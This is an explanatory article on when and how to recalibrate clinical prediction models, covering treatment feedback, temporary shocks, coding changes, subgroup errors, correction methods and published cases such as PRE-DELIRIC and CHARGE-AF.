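Treatment feedback makes a correct prediction look wrong. In intensive care, withholding treatment can also hide a prediction's error. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their invented example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Between 2020 and 2025, doctors deny ECMO to such patients, who die. Retraining then lowers their predicted survival to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save many of them, but the hospital's data can't show this because none of them received it.

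A calibration monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm. If the hospital sees 20 such patients and the model gives each a 9% chance of survival, it predicts about two survivors. Even if the model were right, there would be a 15% chance of seeing none.

The same reasoning applies when doctors withdraw life support because of a prediction. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 95% risk of death, but 20 of them would survive if treatment continued. With continued treatment, 80 would die and the ratio of observed to expected deaths would be 0.84, which would suggest that the model was too pessimistic. If doctors withdrew treatment from everyone, all 100 would die, the ratio would be 1.05, and recalibration would raise the predicted risk further.

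The doctors involved know that these patients died after a decision to stop or withhold treatment, while the record shows only that they died. But the doctors may not be able to tell who would have survived with treatment. If nobody at the hospital has offered ECMO to transplant patients for five years, no doctor there has recently seen one survive on it. Correcting the prediction would require evidence from a hospital that still offers them ECMO, or from a trial.

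### Adapting to a temporary shock

Recalibration uses data from past patients, so a model can adapt to a change just as the change ends. Suppose a hospital admits 400 patients a month, and mortality doubles from 10% to 20% during a two-month wave of infection. Every month, the software recalibrates the model on the latest 2,000 patients with known 30-day outcomes.

| Month | True mortality | Average prediction |
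|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the wave) | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 to 7 | 10% | 14% |
| 8 | 10% | 12% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% |

The software misses the wave completely, then overestimates risk for the next six months. A one-month window wouldn't solve the problem, because it would give predictions of 20% in months 3 and 4, after the wave had ended. Refitting could do more lasting damage, because a model can lose what it learned from earlier patients. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) calls this catastrophic forgetting.

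Outcome data can't show whether a change will last, but staff may be able to predict it. An infection-control nurse can see that new cases are falling, and a surgical manager knows when cancelled operations will restart. Their forecasts can also be wrong. Few people in April 2020 could have said how long the pandemic would last, and in New York the models that nobody updated became badly miscalibrated.

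A real case from the pandemic also favours updating. Feng and colleagues replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco through a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A monitor of the unchanged model raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart suggested that the shift had begun in May. When the researchers retrained the model every ten patients, its AUC rose modestly, from 0.59 to 0.63, and the monitor found no change in calibration. The study doesn't show how the retrained model would have performed after the pandemic.

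The shift may have had both temporary and permanent causes. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and this might reverse. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-sickness drugs, and this might be permanent. The anaesthetists would have known about the new drug policy, but retraining adapted the model to all the changes at once.

Continual retraining can also keep anyone from investigating why a model's performance changed. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it delayed the median alarm after a large change by 80 patients. After a smaller change, the monitor raised an alarm less than half the time, because the updates often restored calibration before enough evidence had built up. Quick recalibration is welcome if the change is real and lasting, but if the cause is a passing wave of illness or a faulty data feed, the software will have adapted to it before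 anyone has looked into it.

### Learning a change in recording

Suppose that recorded severe sepsis at a hospital rises from 50 to 140 of every 1,000 patients, the same 2.8-fold increase that followed the new American payment codes. The patients are no sicker, but recalibration raises the average prediction from 5% to 14%. A patient whose predicted risk was 10% now has one of about 26%, and may trigger an alert for no medical reason.

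A model that predicts death among patients with sepsis would go wrong in the other direction. Suppose 15 of the original 50 patients die, or 30%. The 90 newly recorded patients are milder cases, and nine of them die. Mortality across all 140 is now 17%, so the software lowers everyone's prediction towards 17%, even though the sickest patients still have a risk of 30%.

Billing staff know when the coding rules changed and why the numbers jumped, and clinicians can report that the wards look much the same as before. The software has only the recorded diagnosis, which now refers to a different set of patients. Whether to recalibrate depends on what the hospital wants to predict. If it uses the model to forecast how many sepsis cases it will bill for, the new codes are the right outcome to predict and the update is correct.

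Van Calster and colleagues point out that introducing a model may itself improve how its predictors are measured. For example, nurses who used to estimate breathing rates may start counting them properly because a risk score depends on them. The data then become more accurate, but the model's old weight for breathing rate may no longer fit. A nurse would know that the method had changed, but the database would contain only the new numbers.

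Bad records also do more damage when software learns from them. *Diachronic and synchronic variation* notes that an attacker who feeds false data to a fixed model can affect only individual predictions, but false data fed to a model that keeps learning can affect all later ones. Accidental coding errors can have the same effect.

### Improving the average while a subgroup gets worse

Suppose a new drug halves mortality but is unsafe for patients with kidney failure. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted mortality of 10%, 900 can take it and 100 can't. Now 45 of the 900 die and 10 of the 100, or 5.5% overall. The software lowers every prediction to 5.5%, including those for the 100 patients whose risk is still 10%.

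| | True risk | Error before the update | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 patients who can take the drug | 5% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 patients with kidney failure | 10% | 0 points | 4.5 points |
| Average of all patients | 5.5% | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |

The update improved the predictions overall. The O:E is now 1, and the average error has fallen by four-fifths. But patients with kidney failure had correct predictions before the update, and now their predicted risk is little more than half of their true risk.

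Refitting might separate the groups if kidney failure is one of the model's predictors, but refitting on few deaths makes the model unstable, as in the lung transplant study. Monitoring the subgroup separately is slow. A single test would need about 240 patients with kidney failure to have an 80% chance of detecting this error. A hospital with 400 admissions a month, a tenth of them in this group, would take six months to admit that many, and longer to learn their outcomes.

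A kidney specialist or pharmacist could name the affected group on the day the drug arrived. Software can check any subgroup that someone has defined and recorded, but testing every possible subgroup would produce too many false alarms. Clinicians won't foresee every case either. The VA pneumonia model drifted in men but not in women, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone had predicted this.

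A model can become more dangerous as it becomes more accurate. *Diachronic and synchronic variation* describes a model that learned to classify patients with both pneumonia and asthma as having a low risk of death. The correlation was real, and the usual explanation is that hospitals recognised the danger and gave these patients more intensive care, so fewer of them died. Using the model to decide who could go home would have removed the care that kept them alive. Researchers found the problem before anyone used the model. A model that refits itself could learn such a pattern after deployment and become more accurate as a result, but a lung specialist would immediately doubt that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

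### Statistical corrections for treatment

A hospital can try to remove the effect of treatment before updating a model, but it needs to know which patients clinicians treated and, preferably, whether a prediction prompted the treatment. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking patients affected by predictions.

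Vaid and colleagues tried the two simplest corrections, which are to add treatment to the model as a predictor and to leave treated patients out of the data. In the retraining experiment, the corrections largely restored precision (the share of flagged patients who died) but not specificity. For the mortality model developed after the kidney model, the corrections made no noticeable difference when clinicians had prevented many kidney injuries.

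Adding treatment as a predictor can make some predictions worse. Doctors mostly treat the sickest patients, so treatment is often associated with worse outcomes. As Ansari and colleagues explain, a model may then predict a higher risk for patients because they were treated, and its predictions will be even further from the outcomes of patients whom the treatment saved.

Leaving out treated patients causes a different problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with an average untreated risk of 40%, doctors might treat the 500 who look sicker. Those patients have an untreated risk of 50%, and the other 500 have a risk of 30%. A hospital that looks only at the untreated patients will conclude that the model overestimates risk.

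Feng and colleagues show that a monitor restricted to untreated patients is still valid under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same prediction, and the same values of any other recorded factors that the monitor takes into account, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to the untreated risk. In the example, this is false.
- Treated and untreated patients may differ, but the resulting bias stays constant over time. If the untreated patients' risk is always 10 percentage points below the average, a rise in their risk still reveals a rise in everyone's.

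If the bias is constant, the monitor can detect a change, but software can't read the correct level of risk from the untreated patients. The bias may also change if clinicians begin to distrust a failing model, because they then rely more on their own judgement when choosing whom to treat. In the worst simulated case, this happened at the same moment as the drift, and the monitor's chance of detecting the drift fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such timing unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model failed, but alert clinicians could come close to knowing.

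Doctors trusting the model too much also causes problems. If they treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the monitor is left with hardly any high-risk patients. In the simulations, this substantially delayed the detection of drift that affected mainly high-risk patients, but not of drift that affected low-risk patients equally.

Ansari and colleagues instead keep all the patients and estimate how many events the model prevented. Their correction applies to several measures, including the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who would have the event without the model:

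corrected PPV = observed PPV − (model's effect on the event rate / share of patients flagged)

Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients and doctors treat all of them. Before the model, they treated nobody. The treatment lowers the flagged patients' risk from 40% to 20%, so the model's effect on the overall event rate is −0.20 × 0.10 = −0.02. The observed PPV is 0.20. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, which is the flagged patients' true risk without treatment.

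The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If doctors had chosen the sickest patients to treat and the analysis did not account for this, the treatment might seem to lower the risk by only five percentage points. The corrected PPV would then be 0.25. If the hospital recalibrated the model to that figure, the patients in the worked case would still lose their treatment.

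No test on the hospital's data can prove that the analysis has accounted for every such difference. In the simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, but the simulated clinicians ignored the factors that only a clinician could see, whereas real doctors notice that a patient looks grey or has stopped eating. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and it handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient. It is most robust when the number of treatments can't rise, for instance because intensive care is always full.

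Another approach is to predict the risk under each treatment option. In the worked case, the doctor would see a risk of 40% without treatment and 20% with it. The 200 events among 1,000 treated patients would then match the 20% prediction, rather than making the 40% prediction look wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such models, but note that they ideally require data from randomised trials. Models built from ordinary records depend on the same untestable assumption about unrecorded differences between patients.

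### Leaving some patients unscored

The most direct way to learn what would happen without the model is to withhold its predictions from a random group of patients. Random selection makes this group comparable to the other patients, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. Liley and colleagues suggest keeping such a hold-out group each time the model is updated, but acknowledge that its members lose any benefit from the predictions.

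In the worked case, if the hospital leaves 100 of every 1,000 patients unscored and doctors treat none of them, 40 of those 100 have the event instead of 20. The resulting estimate is still rough, because the 95% range around an observed rate of 40% in 100 patients is about 30% to 50%. To reach the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 events, the hospital would need 250 to 500 unscored patients, and 50 to 100 of the events would have been preventable. Naive updating causes an average of 100 extra events per 1,000 patients, so over a few thousand patients even leaving that many unscored causes fewer extra events. But as long as nothing has changed, leaving the model alone causes none.

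In practice, doctors would treat some of the unscored patients on their own judgement. This would mean fewer extra events, but the group's event rate would reflect the risk under usual care rather than the risk without treatment.

Whether it is ethical to withhold a model's predictions from some patients depends on what doctors already know about the model and on what is at stake. Before anyone has shown that the model helps, withholding its predictions resembles an ordinary clinical trial. Ansari and colleagues warn that once the model is part of standard care, patients without a prediction may be at risk or receive less than their fair share of resources. A hospital could probably defend withholding a nausea score from one patient in ten, but it would struggle to defend withholding a sepsis warning that is known to save lives.

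A hospital group can instead randomise whole wards or hospitals to measure a model's effect on patients, as Balcarcel and colleagues propose. This avoids asking one doctor to use the model for some patients and ignore it for others. But such trials are expensive and can take years from planning to publication, by which time the model may need recalibrating and testing again.

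## Finding the cause of miscalibration before changing the model

Treatment feedback, a change in billing codes and better surgery can all leave a model with an O:E of 0.7. Recalibration software would apply the same correction in each case, though only the improvement in surgery clearly justifies it. Swaminathan and colleagues use the term reflexive recalibration for any mathematical adjustment made in response to miscalibration without considering its cause. They want someone to look for the cause first, but they don't oppose recalibration itself.

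Swaminathan and colleagues take their examples from research papers. Several teams tested the Framingham heart disease model, developed on mostly white patients, in other ethnic groups and found that it overestimated or underestimated risk. The teams replaced Framingham's averages and event rate with those of the new group, without discussing why the error had arisen. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that a separate intercept for each group amounts to a coefficient for race, which researchers now usually avoid unless they have a strong causal reason to include one. They add that recalibration solves a publishing problem by making a model that looked bad look good. The automatic pipelines in earlier sections are reflexive by design, because they have no step for finding the cause.

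### The pathology example

Swaminathan and colleagues imagine a Model X that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery, built on patients from Hospital A. Researchers at Hospital B find it miscalibrated there and recalibrate it, producing Model X*. The cause is a difference in how the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours. The right choice of model then depends on facts about pathology that are not in Hospital B's data:

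| What is true of pathology | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Hospital A's approach is typical and Hospital B's is unusual | Model X in most hospitals |
| Hospital B's approach is typical and Hospital A's is unusual | Model X* in most hospitals |
| Both approaches are common | Whichever model matches the hospital's own pathology |
| Three approaches are common | A third version as well, with each hospital choosing among the three |
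| Hospital A's approach is typical and Hospital B is about to adopt it | Model X, even at Hospital B |

Some invented numbers illustrate the last row. Suppose Model X gives a 30% risk to patients with high-grade tumours and 10% to the rest. Hospital A's pathologists would call 200 of 1,000 tumours high-grade, so the model would correctly predict 140 recurrences. Hospital B's pathologists call 400 of the same tumours high-grade, so the model predicts 180. An intercept update brings the total back to 140 by lowering the two risks to about 24% and 7.5%. If Hospital B then adopts Hospital A's grading, Model X would correctly predict 140 recurrences, but the updated Model X* would predict only 107.

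The example is a weaker argument against automatic updating than it first appears. In the first four rows, Model X* is still the better model for Hospital B, and the harm comes from using it elsewhere. A hospital that updates only its own copy has to worry mainly about the last row. Even there, Model X* is more accurate until the grading changes. The hospital would do best to use Model X* until then and go back to Model X afterwards, which requires someone in pathology to tell whoever maintains the model about the change.

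### Prostate biopsies

Real cases are more complicated because several causes usually operate together. In *A Contemporary Prostate Biopsy Risk Calculator Based on Multiple Heterogeneous Cohorts*, Ankerst, Straubinger and colleagues (2018) tested an online calculator built on a prostate cancer trial from the 1990s, using 5,992 biopsies from eight North American institutions and 10,377 from three European ones. The old calculator underestimated the risk of high-grade cancer by up to nearly 20%. It gives a risk of 7.2% for a 65-year-old white man with a PSA (a blood marker) of 5 ng/ml, a normal rectal examination, no family history and no earlier negative biopsy. The replacement that Ankerst and colleagues built gives him 22.9%.

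Several changes in clinical practice may explain the miscalibration. Doctors now usually take 12 samples per prostate biopsy instead of six, so they find more cancers, and pathologists classify more of those cancers as high-grade. Urologists have also become choosier about whom to biopsy, often repeating the PSA test first, which removes some low-risk men from the data.

The difference in how family history was recorded, which Swaminathan and colleagues emphasise, is a weaker explanation for the underestimate. It may explain why family history has a larger coefficient in the new model, but it can't explain much of the error for a man with no family history. Ankerst and colleagues call this explanation only plausible, and they don't report checking how the clinics took the history. One institution had no family history data.

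The explanation about biopsy samples has more support. Earlier studies had linked more samples to higher detection. The explanation also fits the finding that an earlier negative biopsy lowers the predicted risk more in the new model, as it should if 12 samples miss fewer cancers than six. Knowing this cause also helps to predict the next failure. Ankerst and colleagues warn that their calculator may be poorly calibrated for biopsies guided by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

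### Delirium in intensive care

PRE-DELIRIC uses ten predictors from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to estimate the risk of delirium, a sudden state of confusion. van den Boogaard, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2014), in *Recalibration of the Delirium Prediction Model for ICU Patients (PRE-DELIRIC)*, tried the Dutch model on 1,824 patients in eight units in six other countries. Its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 in the Netherlands, and its predictions were much too extreme. After simpler corrections failed, they settled on this one:

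new log-odds = 0.4724 × old log-odds − 1.0545

An old prediction of 80% becomes 40%, 50% becomes 26%, and 10% becomes 11%.

Swaminathan and colleagues list the study by van den Boogaard and colleagues among their examples of investigating root causes, and name admission policies and sedation protocols as the likely causes. Van den Boogaard and colleagues mentioned both as possibilities, but wrote that they had collected no information that could explain the differences between units, so the study tested neither cause.

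Some of their other findings suggest different explanations. The model had already slightly overestimated risk in the Netherlands. The unit that contributed the most patients had the sickest patients but recorded relatively little delirium, and it never checked its nurses' assessments against an expert's. If the nurses there missed cases, the model would have seemed to overestimate risk even with correct predictions.

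The correction was therefore reflexive, made without knowing why it was needed, yet it worked fairly well at another hospital years later. Papadopoulou, Cowan and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of PREdiction of DELIRium in ICu patients (PRE-DELIRIC) model*, tested both versions on 3,312 intensive care stays in Cambridge between 2017 and 2021. The original had a calibration slope of 0.42 and an intercept of −1.30, while the recalibrated version had 0.91 and 0.18, much closer to the ideal of 1 and 0.

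Recalibration left the delirium model inaccurate for some patients with liver disease. Among 173 such patients in Cambridge, 41.6% developed delirium, and the recalibrated model strongly underestimated the risk for those with predictions above 18%. None of the model's ten predictors measures liver function. A liver specialist who saw the list could have suspected a problem, since a failing liver can itself cause confusion.

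### Atrial fibrillation after a stroke

CHARGE-AF predicts the five-year risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. Ashburner, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Re‐CHARGE‐AF*, applied it to 551 patients discharged from an academic hospital after a stroke. The median predicted risk was 4.8%, but the observed five-year risk was 15.2%. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the gap to referral patterns, since the model was developed in community studies, whereas academic hospitals receive high-risk patients.

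Ashburner and colleagues tried raising the model's baseline risk, but calibration was still poor, so a higher baseline could not be the whole cause. Only refitting all the coefficients gave good calibration, and it raised the c-statistic from 0.64 to 0.70 after adjustment for overfitting. *Re-CHARGE-AF* therefore concludes that the predictors' effects differed as well as the baseline. Referral may still explain some of the miscalibration, but not all of it. Doctors also tend to look harder for atrial fibrillation after a stroke, which would raise the recorded rate at any kind of hospital. The refitted model is based on only 70 events, so it needs testing on other patients.

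Swaminathan and colleagues argue that knowledge of such causes can carry over to new settings without further data collection. CHARGE-AF's results elsewhere make this doubtful. In *Simple Risk Model Predicts Incidence of Atrial Fibrillation*, which introduced the model, correcting the average risk was enough to recalibrate it in the two European cohorts. *Utility of risk prediction models to detect atrial fibrillation in screened participants* reports that an intercept adjustment worked for 2.5 million people, except in the tenth with the highest predictions, where the predicted risk was 1.8% but 1.6% of people had the condition.

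In Dutch general practice, a community setting, *CHARGE-AF in a national routine primary care electronic health records database* reports that the model had a calibration slope of 0.69 and strongly overestimated risk for the patients with the highest predictions. *Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias* reports that the model underestimated risk in a further 174,644 people, and that its slope was only 0.77 after a baseline correction. Clinicians who knew only that they were treating a community population could not have told which correction the model needed.

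### Matching the response to the cause

The table lists a suggested response for each kind of cause. These suggestions come from reasoning about cases like these and are not a tested protocol.

| Response | Suitable cause | Evidence from data | Evidence from clinicians and other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a data mapping | A code, unit or drug name no longer reaches the model correctly | One input jumps on a single date, and correcting the mapping in stored records restores calibration | What changed and when, and which tests or drugs replaced the old ones |
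| Adjust the intercept | Everyone's log-odds have shifted by a similar amount, and the shift will last | The O:E is wrong but the slope is near 1, including in the main subgroups | Why the level changed and whether it will stay there |
| Refit | Predictors have changed their meaning or effect | Errors remain after an intercept-and-slope update, and there are enough events to refit | Which coefficients should have changed, and in which direction |
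| Wait | The cause will soon end, or there are too few outcomes to identify it | The O:E has a wide margin of error | The date of a planned change, or signs that an outbreak is ending |
| Restrict use | The model fails in one group of patients | Calibration is poor in that group and acceptable elsewhere | What sets the group apart that the model doesn't record |
| Switch off | The model ranks patients badly, or using it is worse than ignoring it | The AUC is near 0.5, or treating everyone alike would give better results | Whether staff can work safely without it |

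The decision to wait depends most on staff, because no analysis of past patients can show that Hospital B will change its grading next month. Clinicians' expectations can also support an intercept update. *Assessing a patient's individual risk of biopsy-detectable prostate cancer* (2019) predicted that wider use of MRI would bring lower-risk men to its calculator, and found that a small intercept update could restore the calculator's accuracy in that scenario.

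Data usually provide the stronger evidence for restricting a model's use or switching it off. At every relevant risk threshold, the old prostate calculator did worse than offering every man a biopsy. But a restriction need not be permanent. Engel, Palsdottir and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of the Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group Risk Calculator*, compared two prostate calculators in Swedish men from a screening study. They could not recommend one of the calculators for that population in its current form, but both were useful after recalibration.

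### The case for checking and updating everywhere

Many methodologists advise updating a model when its calibration is poor. Swaminathan and colleagues quote one group that says updating "should be considered", which leaves room to look for causes. Another group says there is "a need to recalibrate" whenever the intercept or slope deviates significantly from the ideal, which leaves much less room to do so. Van Calster and colleagues also favour updating, and EuroSCORE strongly supports their view. A simple intercept update would have removed most of its overestimate at any time in that decade, whether or not anyone knew how much of the improvement came from anaesthesia and how much from surgery.

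In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose recurring local validation, in which every site tests a model before using it and repeats the test regularly. A hospital would first test the model on its historical records, then run it in "silent mode", recording predictions without showing them to clinicians, and fine-tune it on the results. The idea comes from the software industry, where engineers routinely monitor and update deployed models.

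They argue that we should not expect a model to transfer to other hospitals if its inputs reflect how one hospital works, such as when staff order tests. They would want an explanation if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They also doubt that anyone can identify similar hospitals in advance, because two sites with the same patient mix may have different equipment and routines.

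Swaminathan and colleagues object to the resources that local versions require and to the vagueness of "local". Patients in London may differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris, so a national or regional version may not fit either. Collecting enough data is the more serious problem for small units. A five-bed intensive care unit that is always full, with an average stay of four days, admits about 460 patients a year. If 10% develop sepsis, it will take two to four and a half years to collect the 100 to 200 cases that the rule of thumb requires. Such a unit will have to rely on knowledge from elsewhere.

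Nigam Shah of Stanford co-wrote both papers, and their positions are largely compatible. A local check can show that a model is wrong without showing why, and knowing the cause helps to choose the correction. The papers differ mainly on whether knowing the cause can replace a local check. Evidence on the delirium model suggests that it can't where a hospital has enough patients for a check. *Retrospective evaluation of the PRE-DELIRIC score in a Chinese mixed ICU* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) found no significant miscalibration among 580 patients, although a sample of that size can miss moderate errors. In Cambridge, it took a local study to measure how badly the same model performed in patients with liver disease.

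### The cost of searching while the model is wrong

Patients keep getting wrong predictions while the cause is being investigated. Suppose a clinic sees 100 men a month like the 65-year-old above and offers a biopsy when the predicted risk is at least 10%. The old calculator gives each of them a risk of 7.2%, so none is offered a biopsy. If the new calculator is right, about 23 of them have high-grade cancer, and a three-month search for the cause would leave about 69 men with high-grade cancer without the offer of a biopsy. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge that causes are hard to find and that time and data are limited, but they don't estimate the harm caused by the delay.

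Analysts should start with the quickest checks. Comparing the model's inputs before and after a software upgrade can take a day, while a study of pathology grading might take months. If the quick checks find nothing and the error could lead to harmful decisions, the hospital can provisionally correct the level of predicted risk and keep looking for the cause. It should also keep running the old model in the background so that staff can still see the original error, and set a date for the correction to expire unless someone renews it. A provisional correction would be a bad idea if staff suspected treatment feedback.

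### Testing a proposed cause

A plausible clinical explanation for miscalibration can be false, or true but too minor to matter. The causes listed in published papers are mostly explanations that researchers thought of after seeing the results. Swaminathan and colleagues' table lists one model's overestimate of heart disease, diabetes and kidney disease under two headings, once with wider use of statins and blood pressure drugs as the cause and once with a different definition of cardiovascular disease. If the definition caused the overestimate, the hospital should correct how it counts outcomes, whereas wider drug use would justify lowering the predictions. Both may have contributed, but the table doesn't show how much each did.

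Sometimes an analyst can test a suspected cause by rerunning the model. PRE-DELIRIC has a predictor for morphine use, but the Cambridge unit mostly gives fentanyl and remifentanil, which are also opioids. Papadopoulou and colleagues converted these to equivalent doses of morphine, then repeated the analysis counting only morphine itself. The share of patients with no recorded morphine rose from 33.8% to 85.4%, but the AUC fell only from 0.74 to 0.72 and calibration hardly changed. A pharmacist would have been right to call the morphine-only input wrong, but it explained little of the miscalibration.

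An analyst can also calculate how much of a change a variable accounts for. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 5% both for patients with a previous stroke and for everyone else, but the true risk is 15% for stroke patients and 5% for the others. When stroke patients make up 10% of all patients, the O:E is 1.2. If their share rises to 30%, the O:E rises to 1.6, although neither group's risk has changed. If the hospital observes an O:E of 1.9 instead, the new patient mix accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 rise, and something else accounts for the remaining 0.3. The matching in the hip-fracture study served a similar purpose.

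When this kind of analysis identifies a variable but doesn't explain it, it makes sense to ask clinicians. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which 40 clinicians examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy varied from about 0 to 20% between clinicians. A follow-up survey found that clinicians who recorded high rates had asked about hormonal therapy more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. Without the survey, an analyst might have concluded that the patients themselves differed.

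In the pathology example, the most direct test would be to have Hospital A's pathologists regrade Hospital B's slides without knowing which patients relapsed. With the invented numbers above, 100 slides would be enough to show the difference, since Hospital B's pathologists would call about 40 of them high-grade and Hospital A's about 20. Showing that the difference explains the miscalibration would take more slides, because the analysts would have to run Model X with the new grades and compare its predictions with actual recurrences.

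Hospital staff cannot check some other proposed causes. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a suggestion that a cardiovascular model overestimates risk because people now eat less salt and trans fat than when researchers collected its data. Hospital records rarely contain patients' diets, so staff could neither confirm this nor rule it out. They could still measure and correct the overestimate, and record the explanation as a guess.

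## Using clinical knowledge to set the size of an update

Once staff have a credible explanation for miscalibration, they can use it to calculate the update. They can redefine a predictor, choose which coefficients the software may change, discard data from before a known change, add a temporary adjustment, or state how large an effect they expect. Each of these reduces how much the software must estimate from recent patients' data, which helps when there are few such patients and the explanation is correct.

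### The nausea model in Utrecht

Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, updated a model that predicts nausea and vomiting in the 24 hours after surgery. Anaesthetists can use the prediction to decide how many preventive drugs to give. The model came from 1,389 inpatients who had planned surgery in Amsterdam between 1997 and 1999. Before using it at University Medical Center Utrecht, the researchers considered how practice and patients differed, and made three changes:

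1. They changed a definition. The original model counted only lower abdominal and middle ear surgery as high-risk. Too few Amsterdam patients had had upper abdominal or keyhole surgery to show an effect, but later studies had found similar risks. The researchers added both to the high-risk group and assumed that the old coefficient applied to them.
2. They let software re-estimate one coefficient. In the 1990s, inhaled anaesthesia usually meant isoflurane, often with nitrous oxide. Anaesthetists had since cut back on nitrous oxide and were moving to newer gases that seemed to cause less nausea, so the researchers expected a smaller coefficient.
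3. They added a predictor for outpatient surgery. All the Amsterdam patients had stayed in hospital, but about a third of the Utrecht patients were outpatients, who tend to have simpler operations and less nausea.

The software then fitted this formula to 1,847 Utrecht patients from 2004, of whom 653 (35%) had nausea or vomiting:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds + g × inhaled anaesthesia + h × outpatient surgery

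The update multiplied every old coefficient by b, estimated at 0.79, which shrank each by about a fifth. The coefficient for inhaled anaesthesia shrank further, from 0.72 to 0.79 × 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.35. The update also added a coefficient of −1.16 for outpatient surgery. For a 50-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has no history of nausea or motion sickness, and is having a minor operation with inhaled anaesthesia, the original model gives a risk of 56% whether or not she stays overnight. The updated model gives 50% if she stays and 24% if she goes home the same day.

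For comparison, the researchers also built a new model from the same 1,847 patients, with the same predictors but no information from the old coefficients. They tested all three models on 3,822 patients from 2006 and 2007:

| Model | c-statistic | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.57 | not reported |
| Updated | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Newly built | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

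The updated model still underestimated risk. Its calibration intercept was 0.34, so patients with a predicted risk of 40% had an actual risk of about 48%. The share of patients with nausea or vomiting had risen from 35% to 47%, and the predictors accounted for only about a third of that rise (0.16 of 0.50 on the log-odds scale). A technical problem had also lost the outcomes of 25% of the later patients, which makes the 47% less certain. Kappen and colleagues note that updating the intercept would fix the error, but nothing they knew about anaesthesia in 2004 had led them to expect the error.

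The study is good evidence that clinicians can name the right predictors. Changing only the intercept and slope could not have raised the c-statistic, so the better ranking must have come from the three clinical changes. The study is weaker evidence for restricting which coefficients may change, since the newly built model ranked patients equally well with all of its coefficients estimated freely. But keeping the old coefficients probably helped with smoking. Studies consistently find less nausea in smokers, and the coefficient for smoking was −0.50 in the updated model but only −0.07 in the new model, which was fitted to the Utrecht patients alone. In the COPD study, Feng and colleagues also used clinical knowledge to restrict revision to three predictors, but doing so added almost nothing.

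Knowledge of the hospital's routines also helped with missing data. The type of surgery was sometimes not yet coded when the anaesthetist needed a prediction. The researchers knew that gynaecologists often operate on the abdomen and ophthalmologists never do, and that most specialties use only one or two operating rooms. Software could therefore estimate the type of surgery from the surgeon's specialty or the operating room. When the researchers replaced three of the predictors with such estimates, the c-statistic was 0.67, compared with 0.65 when they filled in averages instead.

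### Discarding data from before a change

If staff know when a change happened, the software can update the model using only patients admitted afterwards, without a drift detector to choose the window. Suppose a new treatment cuts mortality from 10% to 8%, and the hospital has outcomes for 4,000 patients from before the treatment and 800 from after it. An intercept update on all 4,800 patients would set the average prediction at 9.7%, while an update on only the 800 recent patients would set it at 8% on average, with a typical error of about one percentage point due to chance.

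If the treatment did nothing, discarding data would raise the typical error from about 0.4 points with all 4,800 patients to about 1.1 points with the 800. Software can reduce this risk by fitting both versions and comparing them on the next few hundred patients, although the difference will often be too small to detect.

### Adjustments with an end date

Some changes are temporary, and staff may know roughly when they will end. Suppose infection-control staff had predicted that the two-month wave of infection in the earlier example would double mortality from 10% to 20%. The hospital could have added 0.81 to every patient's log-odds, set the adjustment to expire after two months, and excluded those months from later updates. If the staff were right, the predictions would have been correct throughout.

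The end date also limits the damage if the staff are wrong. If the wave never arrives, the 800 patients admitted in those two months get predicted risks twice as high as they should be, and then the error stops. If the wave lasts longer than expected, predictions fall back to 10% too early, and someone has to renew the adjustment.

The hospital must keep the adjustment separate from the model's own intercept. If the wave doesn't arrive, fewer patients will die than predicted, and the software may cancel the adjustment by lowering the intercept by 0.81. When the adjustment expires, the predicted risk would then drop to about 5%, half of the true risk. The hospital can prevent this by excluding the adjusted months from updates or by recalibrating from the unadjusted predictions.

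No published study seems to have tested dated adjustments in a clinical prediction model. The closest evidence comes from companies that adjust their sales forecasts for promotions.

### Stating an expected effect as a prior

Experts can also say how large a change they expect and how sure they are, and let the data correct them. Their expectation then serves as a Bayesian prior. Each of the two estimates gets a weight, which is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

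combined estimate = (prior weight × prior estimate + data weight × data estimate) / (prior weight + data weight)

Suppose experts expect a new treatment to cut mortality from 10% to 8%. This is a change in the intercept of −0.245, and they give it a standard deviation of 0.15. Of the first 400 patients, 36 die. That is 9%, or a change of −0.116 with a standard error of 0.175. If all the patients have about the same risk, the calculation is:

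1. The prior's weight is 1/0.15² = 44.4.
2. The data's weight is 1/0.175² = 32.7.
3. The combined estimate is (44.4 × −0.245 + 32.7 × −0.116) / 77.1 = −0.19.
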